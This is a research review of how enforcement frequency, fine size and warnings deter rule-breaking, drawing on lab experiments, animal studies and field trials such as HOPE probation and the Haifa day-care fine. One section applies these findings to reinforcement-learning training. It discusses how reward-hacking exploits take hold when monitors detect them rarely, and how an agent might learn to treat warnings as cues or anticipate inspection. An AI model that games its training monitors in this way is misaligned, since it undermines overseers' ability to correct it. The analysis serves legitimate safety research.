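In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender responds the same way to small, frequent fines and large, rare ones if the average loss is equal. Experiments that repeatedly expose people to the same temptation contradict this. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 816 students and paid online participants had many chances to earn extra money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked the answers. Then the researchers announced that they would check a random sample and fine each false answer they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines and the other faced rare checks with large fines, but the average loss per violation was the same for both.

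Frequent checks with small fines reduced violations much more. The difference was greatest among people who had cheated most when nobody was checking. It persisted when participants knew the size of the fine in advance but not how often checks would happen. The difference grew as inspections became rarer and disappeared at moderate inspection rates.

The American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), a general-audience account of the research, adds that when enforcement reaches fewer than 10% of violations, raising that share by a few percentage points cuts violations drastically. It also suggests that people would change their behaviour if they often received "perhaps a small fine and maybe just a warning". The experiments support only the fine, because participants lost money for every detected violation under both policies.

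Earlier experiments had favoured severe penalties, but in most of them people made a single choice after reading the odds. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) cites a well-known case in which 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, so most people gave the rare large loss extra weight. The bias reverses when people learn the odds from experience. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) describes a repeated task in which most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 32 to a certain loss of 3, although the gamble lost slightly more on average.

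### Deciding from a few remembered cases

The proposed explanation is that people facing a familiar choice recall a few past occasions and pick the option that turned out best in them. A small sample usually leaves out rare events. If inspectors punish 5% of violations, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of five remembered violations was punished. If they punish 50%, the chance is 3%.

The table extends the example. In every row, a violation gains 1 and the average fine is 1.5, so violating loses 0.5 on average. The last column gives the chance that violating still looks profitable to someone who averages five remembered violations.

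| Violations punished | Fine | No fine among five memories | Violating looks profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 77% | 77% |
| 10% | 15 | 59% | 59% |
| 25% | 6 | 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 3 | 3% | 19% |

The pattern matches the findings of Teodorescu and colleagues. Moving from 5% to 10% makes a large difference even though the fine halves, while moving from 25% to 50% makes little difference. In the first three rows, a larger fine would change nothing, because one remembered fine is already enough to make violating look like a mistake, but offenders usually don't remember one.

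Erev and Marx report that after a rare, large loss, people were least inclined to avoid the risk three rounds later and most inclined to avoid it 11 to 16 rounds later. The American Technion Society says the effect of a heavy punishment wears off quickly, but forgetting alone wouldn't produce this pattern. Erev and Marx suggest that people rely on past occasions that resemble the present one, including in their recent outcomes. Few earlier occasions came just after a large loss. In one worked example, a person in that position has about 5 similar occasions to draw on instead of 44, and those few probably make the risk look worth taking. If so, someone who has just paid a heavy fine may soon be unusually willing to offend again.

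### Punishing the first violations

If consistency matters so much, an enforcer with few resources might do best to concentrate them. Erev and colleagues analyse a case in which an enforcer can punish only some of the people tempted to break a rule. If it picks offenders at random, widespread violation can persist, because each offender is less likely to be punished when others offend too. If it commits to punishing the first violations, nobody gains by offending first, even when the fine is only slightly larger than the benefit of offending.

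In the experiment, 80 students played in groups of four for 200 rounds. In each round, a student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. Pressing the left button always earned 1 point. Pressing the right button counted as a violation and earned 3 points, or 0 if the software punished it. Nobody told the students there was a rule, so they could learn only from the points they earned.

Under the first policy, the software punished one randomly chosen violator per round. A lone violator therefore always got 0, but when all four violated, each averaged 2.25 points, more than twice the reward for complying. Under the second policy, the software punished every violation until it had used up 200 punishments.

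| Result | One punishment per round | First 200 violations punished |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that were violations | 67% | 8% |
| Violations per group | 536 | 56 |
| Punishments per group | more than 190 | 56 |

The consistent policy reduced violations by almost 90% and used less than a third as many punishments, because the students stopped violating long before the available punishments ran out. Erev and colleagues call such punishment "gentle", but it left students worse off than if they had complied, since a punished violation earned 0 and complying would have earned 1.

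In their simulations, the method failed when violations were unlikely to be detected, even when the researchers raised the fine to keep the average per violation at 3. Simulated learners facing the consistent policy violated in 11% of choices when the chance of detection was 90%, in 29% when it was 30%, and in 54% when it was 10% and the fine was 30. The method also failed when punishments were scarce. With one available for every ten rounds, the supply ran out before the learners had learned that violating left them worse off, and they violated 83% of the time.

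A second experiment came closer to testing warnings. Following the university's instructions, exam supervisors drew a seating map at the start of each exam, which kept them from watching students when cheating began. In each of seven courses, the researchers randomly chose one of two exam rooms and had its supervisors delay the map by 50 minutes. They expected the supervisors to use that time to glance at students, warn them aloud and move them to other seats. In all seven courses, students in the room with the delayed map rated cheating as less common, relative to other exams, than students in the other room did.

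The result is weaker evidence for warnings than it may seem. The researchers did not count instances of cheating or warnings, so the ratings may reflect how closely the supervisors seemed to be watching. The students also had reasons to take a warning seriously, because a supervisor who gave one could also move them, which would take time from the exam, and the map that could support a formal accusation still came later.

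### Notices with a penalty behind them

Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002), in *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, propose a "bad lottery", in which offenders learn immediately that their violation was detected but are penalized later, and only with some probability. They present this as an effective substitute for immediate punishment, which can be too expensive to apply often.

The small-sample account may explain why notices followed by a lottery for fines could work. If an enforcer sends a notice for half of all violations and later fines one in ten of those, only 5% of violations lead to a fine. Someone who recalls five violations will then recall no fine 77% of the time, but no notice only 3% of the time. As long as people dislike the notice because a fine might follow, almost every small sample includes something unpleasant. This is the clearest case of a warning that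 deters because a penalty may follow, a threat the notice would not carry without the lottery.

Delay in punishment may matter less than one would expect. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* describes an experiment that varied both when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment arrived. Deterrence did not simply weaken as the delay grew.

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) experimentally compared two designs for a pandemic phone app. One improved the alerts that protect users from other people's reckless behaviour, and the other added a mechanism that made recklessness less rewarding. Several standard models of choice predicted that both would work, but the enforcement design worked substantially better. The alerts protected potential victims and did not reprimand offenders, so this is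 only indirect evidence about warnings.

Even a warning that is reliably followed by a penalty can fail to deter people who don't know what triggered it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, had students earn points by clicking on two planets. Clicks on one planet sometimes attracted a pirate ship, which appeared for six seconds and then took a share of the student's points unless they had managed to activate a shield. In one experiment, the ship followed either 10% of clicks on that planet and took 40% of the points, or 40% of clicks and took 10%. Students avoided the planet more when the losses were frequent and small. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (2025) reports the same result in a later sample.

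Across three experiments with 404 students, 104 learned from experience to avoid the dangerous planet. Another 191 avoided it only after the researchers explained which planet attracted the pirates, and 109 largely kept choosing it even then. Students were more likely to fall into this last group when attacks were rare. All three groups disliked the pirate ship and knew that it meant an attack, but those who failed to learn from experience had not connected the ship with their own clicks. An accurate warning that people recognise and dislike can therefore fail to reduce the behaviour that triggers it. These results call for caution because the researchers excluded many volunteers for inattention, and only 94 of 215 remained in the experiment that matched average losses.

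### What people infer from the size of a fine

An inexperienced offender may try to guess the detection rate from the penalty. A severe fine could suggest that the authorities care and are watching closely, or that they are using a threat to save money on inspections. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested these inferences with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for a charity. Another set the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%. Depending on the version of the game, either a player chose the fine or a computer drew it at random, from 100 to 1,900 points. The potential taker saw the fine but not the detection rate, and could earn money by guessing the rate correctly.

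On average, the guesses barely depended on the fine. From the lowest fine to the highest, they rose by 3 percentage points in two versions of the game and fell by 5 in the third. But the potential takers disagreed with each other, with about 34% expecting detection to rise with the fine, 33% expecting it to fall, 20% expecting no change, and the rest showing no clear pattern. When players chose the fines deliberately, higher fines did come with more detection, as the first group expected.

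Higher fines still reduced taking. In the version where different players set the fine and the detection rate, the researchers' statistical model implies that about 74% of people who expected low detection would take the money at the lowest fine, compared with between 32% and 48% at the three higher fines. The money at stake can explain this without players inferring anything about monitoring. At a fine of 100, taking is profitable on average even at the highest detection rate, while at 1,300 it is profitable only if the detection rate is below about 54%.

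People in this experiment did not generally treat a small fine as a sign of lax monitoring, which counts against the idea that mild responses automatically suggest weak enforcement. But each person made only one decision, and the mildest response was still a fine, so the experiment can't show what people conclude after repeated warnings that lead to nothing. What people know about the fine also matters. In the lying experiment in *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, participants lied less when they knew only the minimum fine than when they knew the full distribution of fines.

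### Signals that gain and lose their effect

In animal experiments, researchers can turn a meaningless tone or light into a warning by repeatedly presenting it before a shock. They then arrange for the signal alone to follow each press of a lever that delivers food. According to the review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (2018), the animal then presses less. Psychologists call such a signal a *conditioned punisher*. The signal is harmless in itself and gets its effect from the earlier pairing with the shock.

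*Punishment*, a 1966 survey by Azrin and Holz and a standard reference that Erev and colleagues cite, describes how a conditioned punisher, a signal previously paired with shocks, loses its power to suppress behaviour once shocks stop following it. This is the closest animal parallel to an empty warning. The signal keeps working for a while because of the earlier pairing, then its effect fades. The fading shows only that the animal has stopped responding to that signal. The expectation claim requires more, since a rat that ignores one tone may still respond to a different one.

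The consequence must also be strong enough for the signal to suppress behaviour. In the rat experiment in *Ethograms predict visual fear conditioning status in rats* (2025), a visual cue paired with a shock of 0.15 or 0.25 milliamps suppressed behaviour no more than a cue not paired with the shock. At 0.35 and 0.50 milliamps, the paired cue did suppress behaviour. The cue appeared regardless of what the rats did, so the experiment measured their response to a threat, not the effect of punishing a particular action.

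Very weak punishment may even encourage the behaviour. Solomon (1964), reviewing work on animals that had learned a response through reward, reports that the effect of a shock depends on its strength. The strongest shocks suppress the response completely, and weaker ones suppress it partly or only for a time. The weakest can serve as a cue, make the response more vigorous or act as a reward. Similarly, if a warning appears only when a forbidden shortcut is about to succeed, a learner could come to treat it as a sign that reward is near.

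Azrin and Holz report that animals tolerate a strong punishment better if it has increased gradually than if it starts at full strength. They therefore recommend introducing punishment at full intensity and applying it to every response. This is a reason not to start with a mild reprimand and slowly escalate, as is common, at least if the early steps are too weak to stop the behaviour. The finding is compatible with mild punishment that is consistent and sufficient from the first violation.

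Compliance produced by perfectly consistent punishment might disappear quickly when enforcement lapses. Animals rewarded for every response tend to give up sooner when rewards stop than animals rewarded only sometimes, and punishment might work the same way. Erev and colleagues raise this concern but note that most of the evidence comes from reward. They also argue that gentle punishment is easier to sustain, so lapses need not occur.

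Suppression also depends on where it was learned. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, a review, describes experiments in which animals learned to seek a reward in one setting and were punished for seeking it in another. When they returned to the first setting, they resumed seeking the reward. They had retained the original behaviour and learned to withhold it where it was punished.

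### Which mechanisms could operate in training

Simple learning from payoffs is the mechanism most likely to carry over to *policy-gradient* training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. Besides their main simulation, whose learners recall past occasions, Erev and colleagues tried two models in which a learner only adjusts its tendencies or estimates after each outcome. Punishing the first violations consistently was expected to keep its advantage in both. A developer could apply this by running the most reliable monitor from the start of training, before an exploit becomes common. But the 30% detection level at which the method weakened depends on the payoffs in the main simulation, so it can't be used to decide how accurate a monitor must be.

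A policy doesn't store individual rollouts to sample from, so the small-sample account doesn't apply literally. Over enough updates, training that averages rewards would give a rare, large penalty its full weight. Early in training, however, chance has a similar effect. At a detection rate of 5%, there is a 77% chance that a policy's first five violations all go undetected, and if the exploit earns more reward than the alternatives, each undetected violation makes the next more likely. The habit may be well established by the time the first penalty arrives, and because GRPO has limited sensitivity to the size of a penalty, a very large one can't make up for the delay.

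Conditioned punishment can work without fear, but only in some training methods. Many reinforcement-learning systems include a *critic*, a second network that predicts the remaining reward. Suppose a notice sometimes appears in the policy's input, and a penalty of 10 follows one notice in ten. An accurate critic lowers its prediction by 1 whenever the notice appears. If training uses these predictions to assign credit step by step, it discourages the action that triggered the notice, even in rollouts with no penalty. If the penalties stop, the critic learns to stop lowering its prediction after a notice, and the effect disappears, as it does in animals.

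Basic GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the notice has no such effect. Only fined rollouts score lower. Perry and colleagues' bad lottery would then be an ordinary penalty that follows detection 10% of the time, and the frequent notices that make it attractive to people would add nothing.

Gradually increasing penalties could also fail in training. The algorithm does not get used to punishment as animals do, but weak early penalties, such as the small starting multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning, give a shortcut time to become established. Comparing a rising penalty with one set at its final size from the start would show how much this matters, but the experiments with fixed penalties did not do this.

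Punishing people heavily has a side effect that resembles the inaction trap. Erev and colleagues give the example of a child punished so severely for spelling errors that he learns to avoid writing. The child avoids writing because of an emotional association, but a policy can stop acting without one.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, studied a system in which people were moved, based on their records, between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Even a violation with a small immediate fine can hurt the offender in such a system, because it exposes them to stricter treatment later. Participants changed their behaviour less sharply than a fully rational model predicted, which the researchers attribute to limits on people's reasoning.

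Policy-gradient training usually scores each rollout separately, so it can't teach this kind of caution. If a violation leads a developer to inspect the next hundred rollouts more closely, any penalties apply to those later rollouts, and the update that reinforced the violation stays unchanged. But an agent that can read its own record during a task could work out that a warning will bring closer inspection, if the record or its earlier training gives it a reason to expect this.

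Empty warnings could do harm in training without any such reasoning, as Solomon's weakest category suggests. If a warning appears mainly where an exploit works, rewarded violations could teach the policy to use the warning as a cue. The policy could then violate more often with a warning than without one, which would go beyond the loss of effect that Azrin and Holz describe.

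## Field studies of warnings, fines and inspections

Police officers, tax offices and regulators usually choose who gets a warning and who gets a penalty. If they are lenient with people who seem unlikely to offend again, those people will have better records afterwards, even if the leniency had no effect. A fair comparison needs people whose treatment differed for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

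### Drivers with discounted fines

Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, found that a driver's speeding fine in Florida depends partly on which highway patrol officer is on duty. The fine rises by $75 once a driver exceeds the limit by more than nine miles per hour. About a third of the patrol's speeding tickets record exactly nine over the limit, and less than 1% record eight or ten, because many officers write down a lower speed as a favour. About a quarter of officers almost never do this.

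The researchers compared drivers ticketed by strict officers with drivers ticketed by lenient officers in the same county, month and shift. Their sample had 1.7 million tickets from 1,960 officers. A $125 higher fine reduced the share of drivers with a new traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. New speeding offences fell by 8.5%. The effect faded after about a year.

A simple comparison of large and small fines gives the opposite answer. In the raw data, each additional $100 is associated with a 3.6-point higher rate of reoffending, so a $125 increase would seem to raise reoffending by 4.5 points. This pattern appears because officers reserved full fines for the drivers most likely to reoffend. Full fines also deterred these drivers least, so the discounts went to people who would have responded more strongly than average to a full fine.

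Both groups faced the same penalties for any future offence, so the difference must come from having paid more. This is good evidence that the size of a penalty matters to people who have already received one, but only indirect evidence about warnings, because the lenient group still paid a fine and Florida's records leave out drivers who received only a warning.

### Letters to suspected evaders

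An Austrian experiment assigned warnings at random. Austrian households had to register their televisions and radios and pay more than €200 a year, but could receive the public channels without paying. Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, worked with the collection authority, which wrote to a random 95% of more than 50,000 suspected evaders and asked them to explain within 14 days why they were not paying. Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people who got a letter had registered, compared with 0.8% of those who got none.

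The letter imposed no penalty, so it was a warning in the strict sense, and it worked on some recipients. But it also reminded them of the rule, enclosed a form and a prepaid envelope, and told them that the authority suspected them. In a separate survey, people who read the letters estimated a higher risk of detection. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed to the effect.

Real enforcement also backed the letter. Inspectors visited suspected evaders at home, and evaders could be fined up to €2,180. Some versions of the letter added a paragraph saying that an inspector would follow up if the recipient did not answer. This was true whichever letter people got, but stating it raised registrations by about one more percentage point. The paragraph had a strong effect on evaders who could face severe sanctions and no effect on people who faced no real risk of one. Appeals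 to fairness and the information that 94% of Austrians paid had no overall effect.

People who registered after the threat were more likely to cancel within six months (2.96% against 1.63%). The threat increased registrations by about 15%. If people who would have registered anyway cancelled at the usual rate, about 12% of the additional registrants cancelled. Most of the compliance that the threat produced therefore lasted at least six months without another letter.

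Tax authorities have had mixed results with similar letters. Fellner and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which taxpayers reported more income after learning that an audit was either certain or 50% likely. In Minnesota, a letter announcing a high audit risk led people on low and middle incomes to report more, but people on high incomes reported lower tax liabilities. The researchers suggest that rich taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation and opened with a low figure. An Australian letter had no significant effect.

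These trials measure the effect of a fresh warning from an authority that can act on it. None of them sent people repeated warnings that were never followed by consequences.

### Warning first, with sanctions in reserve

Many regulators warn first as a matter of policy. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) contrasts a deterrence strategy with a cooperative one, in which inspectors enforce flexibly and consider the circumstances of each violation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite combined the two in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which describes a pyramid of responses. Persuasion, which regulators use most, is at the bottom, followed by warning letters, fines, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence.

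They argue for starting at the bottom because many firms break rules through ignorance or carelessness and will comply when someone explains the problem. Persuasion is cheap, and punishing a firm that meant well can turn it into an opponent that contests every finding. A regulator that begins gently can keep its resources for firms that refuse to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that persuasion works better when the sanctions at the top are severe, because firms know what refusal could lead to.

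This is why the success of responsive regulation would not show that empty warnings work. Suppose a violation saves a firm $10,000 a year. A warning costs the firm nothing, but ignoring it brings a 30% chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected fine of $15,000 exceeds the savings, so the firm complies, and the regulator records a warning followed by compliance. If the regulator stopped issuing fines and firms found out, the same warning would give them no financial reason to comply.

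Warning first weakens deterrence even when the threat of a fine is real, because a firm isn't fined the first time it is caught. If inspectors have a 20% chance of visiting each year, a firm can expect to violate for about five years before its first warning, saving about $50,000.

Evidence from water pollution suggests that the harsher penalties in the upper levels of the pyramid account for much of its deterrent effect. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Non-monetary sanctions, the category closest to a formal warning, had no detectable effect, and an additional fine reduced violations considerably more than an additional inspection. Regulators may have sent non-monetary sanctions to plants whose problems were hard to fix, which would hide some of the sanctions' benefit.

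The fine deterred violations almost as well at other plants in the state as at the plant that paid it. The other plants had lost nothing, so their own experience of punishment can't explain the change. Shimshack and Ward attribute it to the regulator's reputation. This supports the part of the expectation claim that says people adjust to what they think an enforcer will do, but it doesn't show that unenforced warnings damage the enforcer's reputation.

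Other research on companies is less encouraging. A review of 116 studies, described in van Rooij and Fine's *How to Punish a Corporation*, found no consistent deterrent effect of sanctions on corporate crime, and weaker effects in the newer and better-designed studies. Van Rooij and Fine suggest that punishment may have been too rare in many of these studies to deter. Authorities also often fail to collect the fines they impose, and the US Department of Justice collects only 4%. A company that never pays its fine has in effect received a warning, so research that counts fines imposed may be mixing warnings with penalties.

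### Tipping a group into compliance

*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), a paper by Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, shows how an enforcer without enough staff to back every warning can still get high compliance. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the paper, gives the example of a teacher. She can deal with the one child who throws a spitball in a quiet class, but in an unruly class she is busy breaking up a fight, and the children learn that they can throw spitballs without being punished. The same teacher and children could end up in either situation.

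The post gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. Al chooses first and knows that if he violates, Bob will too, so both violate and the enforcer punishes one of them. If the enforcer could punish two people per round, both would comply and neither would be punished.

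The enforcer can get the same result without more capacity by announcing that Al will be the one punished if both violate. Al then complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that 100 people face this choice and the enforcer can punish ten of them per round. If twelve violate, each expects to lose 15 × 10/12 = $12.50, which is more than they gain, so the number of violators falls. If 20 violate, each expects to lose only $7.50, which is less than they gain, so others have a reason to join them. The tipping point is 15 violators. Once all 100 are violating, an enforcer who picks people at random must be able to punish 67 in a single round before complying becomes cheaper. Once fewer than 15 are violating, being able to punish ten is enough. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect, and so can concentrating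 on a few people until they comply and then adding others.

In the successful version, the enforcer issues a warning and never punishes anyone. The warning works because Al believes that the enforcer would act. A record of that group would show warnings but no penalties or violations, so it could be misread as proof that warnings work without consequences. *When Brute Force Fails*, an earlier report by Kleiman, similarly argues that very lenient and very severe regimes can both hand out little punishment in total, while moderate ones hand out more. The amount of punishment on record is therefore a poor guide to how well an authority enforces a rule.

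The model assumes that the enforcer detects every violation and that people understand the threat. In a laboratory experiment by Erev and colleagues, punishing the first violations nearly eliminated the rest, which suggests that people can also learn about the threat from experience. In training, an automated monitor can score every rollout, so limited capacity matters mainly when people have to review the flags.

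### Probation in Hawaii and four other states

A probation programme in Hawaii tried to put these ideas into practice. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that under ordinary probation, an officer who found a violation could either "work with" the offender, which meant encouraging better behaviour, or ask the court to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison. Offenders could therefore collect many warnings before a sudden and very severe penalty.

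In 2004, Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). At an initial hearing, the judge warned probationers that every violation would mean jail. They had to call a hotline each morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day, and at first they were tested at least once a week. Anyone who failed a test was taken into custody at once, usually saw a judge within three days and spent a few days in jail.

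Hawken and Kleiman randomly assigned 330 people to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, and followed them for a year. The US Justice Department later funded a larger trial of 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice summarises the results in *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018).

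| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary probation | Four states: HOPE | Four states: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Convicted again | – | – | 28% | 26% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% | – | – |
| Average days of incarceration in sentences | 138 | 267 | – | – |

The Hawaiian results were impressive, especially the drug tests, because people on HOPE were tested without notice while the others knew the dates in advance. In an earlier pilot, 60% of participants had no positive test in the year after the warning hearing. Judges in Hawaii gave jail terms of different lengths at first, then found that the length made no difference to later violations. But HOPE combined a clear warning, frequent testing and certain punishment, and the trial did not test these separately.

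Some of the benefit lasted. The National Institute of Justice's *Hopeful Approach* reports that people in the HOPE group averaged 0.91 new charges over 76 months, compared with 1.12 in the control group. This 19% reduction was much smaller than the first-year difference in arrests. *HOPE II*, a follow-up evaluation, found that offenders thought punishment was more likely than their probation officers did. The threat may therefore have deterred people more than actual enforcement warranted.

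In the four other states, HOPE made no meaningful difference to arrests, revocations or convictions. It did improve some behaviour that officers checked directly, as fewer people missed a visit to their probation officer (30% against 44%) or failed to pay their fees and fines (11% against 18%). More people on HOPE had a recorded violation (89% against 82%), but they also had more drug tests, so better detection probably explains some of this difference. Consistent penalties seem to have taught people to keep appointments without making them generally more law-abiding.

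*Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) concludes that programmes like HOPE are unlikely to improve outcomes and reduce costs for most moderate- to high-risk offenders. The Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation* defends the approach. It objects that people in the trial had to follow too many rules, that the sites used jail as the only sanction, and that jail terms averaged more than ten days per violation, compared with two days for most violations in Hawaii at the time of writing.

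The Marron Institute also objects that the evaluation began on the programme's first day. The first people to enter did much worse than later ones, which the institute explains by saying that a programme needs time to become credible. If so, offenders used to lenient probation may have had to see the new threats carried out before they believed them, as the expectation claim would predict. But staff were also learning to run the programme, which could produce the same pattern.

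A later meta-analysis, *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, gives the defenders only limited support. It combined 24 evaluations from 18 studies and found a statistically significant but very small reduction in reoffending (an effect of −0.058). Differences in how the programmes worked explained little of the variation in their results. If long jail terms or too many rules had caused the failure in the four states, programmes without those faults should have done clearly better.

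### When a small fine increased lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied a penalty that was certain but very small, whereas HOPE's were short but unpleasant. They recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four never introduced it.

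The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the weekly counts in the paper.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled, from about 5% of all pick-ups to 11%, and did not fall when the fine ended. Ten centres is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Between the first four weeks and the last four, lateness rose in all six centres with the fine and in none of the others. If the fine had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the six centres randomly chosen for it were also the six with the largest increases.

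The break-even inequality can't explain this result. A fine of 10 shekels makes lateness slightly more expensive, so it should reduce lateness a little or leave it unchanged. Gneezy and Rustichini propose that the fine changed how parents saw the situation and offer several explanations of how.

The first account is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as expelling the child. Suppose being late is worth 20 shekels to a parent, expulsion would be as bad as losing 1,000, and the parent sees a 5% chance that one more late pick-up will lead to it. The expected loss is 50 shekels, so the parent comes on time. When the fine is introduced, the parent concludes from it that losing 10 shekels is the worst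 that can happen. The official penalty has risen from 0 to 10, but the expected loss has fallen from 50 to 10, which is less than being late is worth, so the parent comes late. Removing the fine doesn't bring back the old worry, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

The second account, which gave the paper its title, is about social norms. Parents may have seen the teachers' extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, then felt free to buy as much as they wanted once it had a price. This explains why lateness rose at first, but not why it stayed high after the price was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, that something once sold remains a commodity. They also consider a third possibility, that one more late parent hardly inconveniences a teacher who is already waiting with other children, so lateness sustains itself once it becomes common.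 They conclude that they cannot decide between the information and norm accounts from their data.

The day-care result may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to online participants and asked how late they expected to be. Fines reduced expected lateness, and participants' moral and social concerns did not shift in the way the norm account predicts. The study is weaker evidence against the information account than against the norm account. The real parents became later over several weeks, apparently because they were testing whether anything worse than the fine would follow, and participants who only read a description could not do that.

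The information account is closest to the expectation claim. On this account, parents learned from a mild response that they had nothing worse to fear, and kept acting on that after the response ended. This requires a learner that starts with some expectation of a larger penalty. A small fine can't remove that expectation from a policy that never had it, but a language model may have acquired it from text. That could be why some of the purchasing agents tested by Okamoto and colleagues followed a rule alone more often than a rule with a small fine attached.
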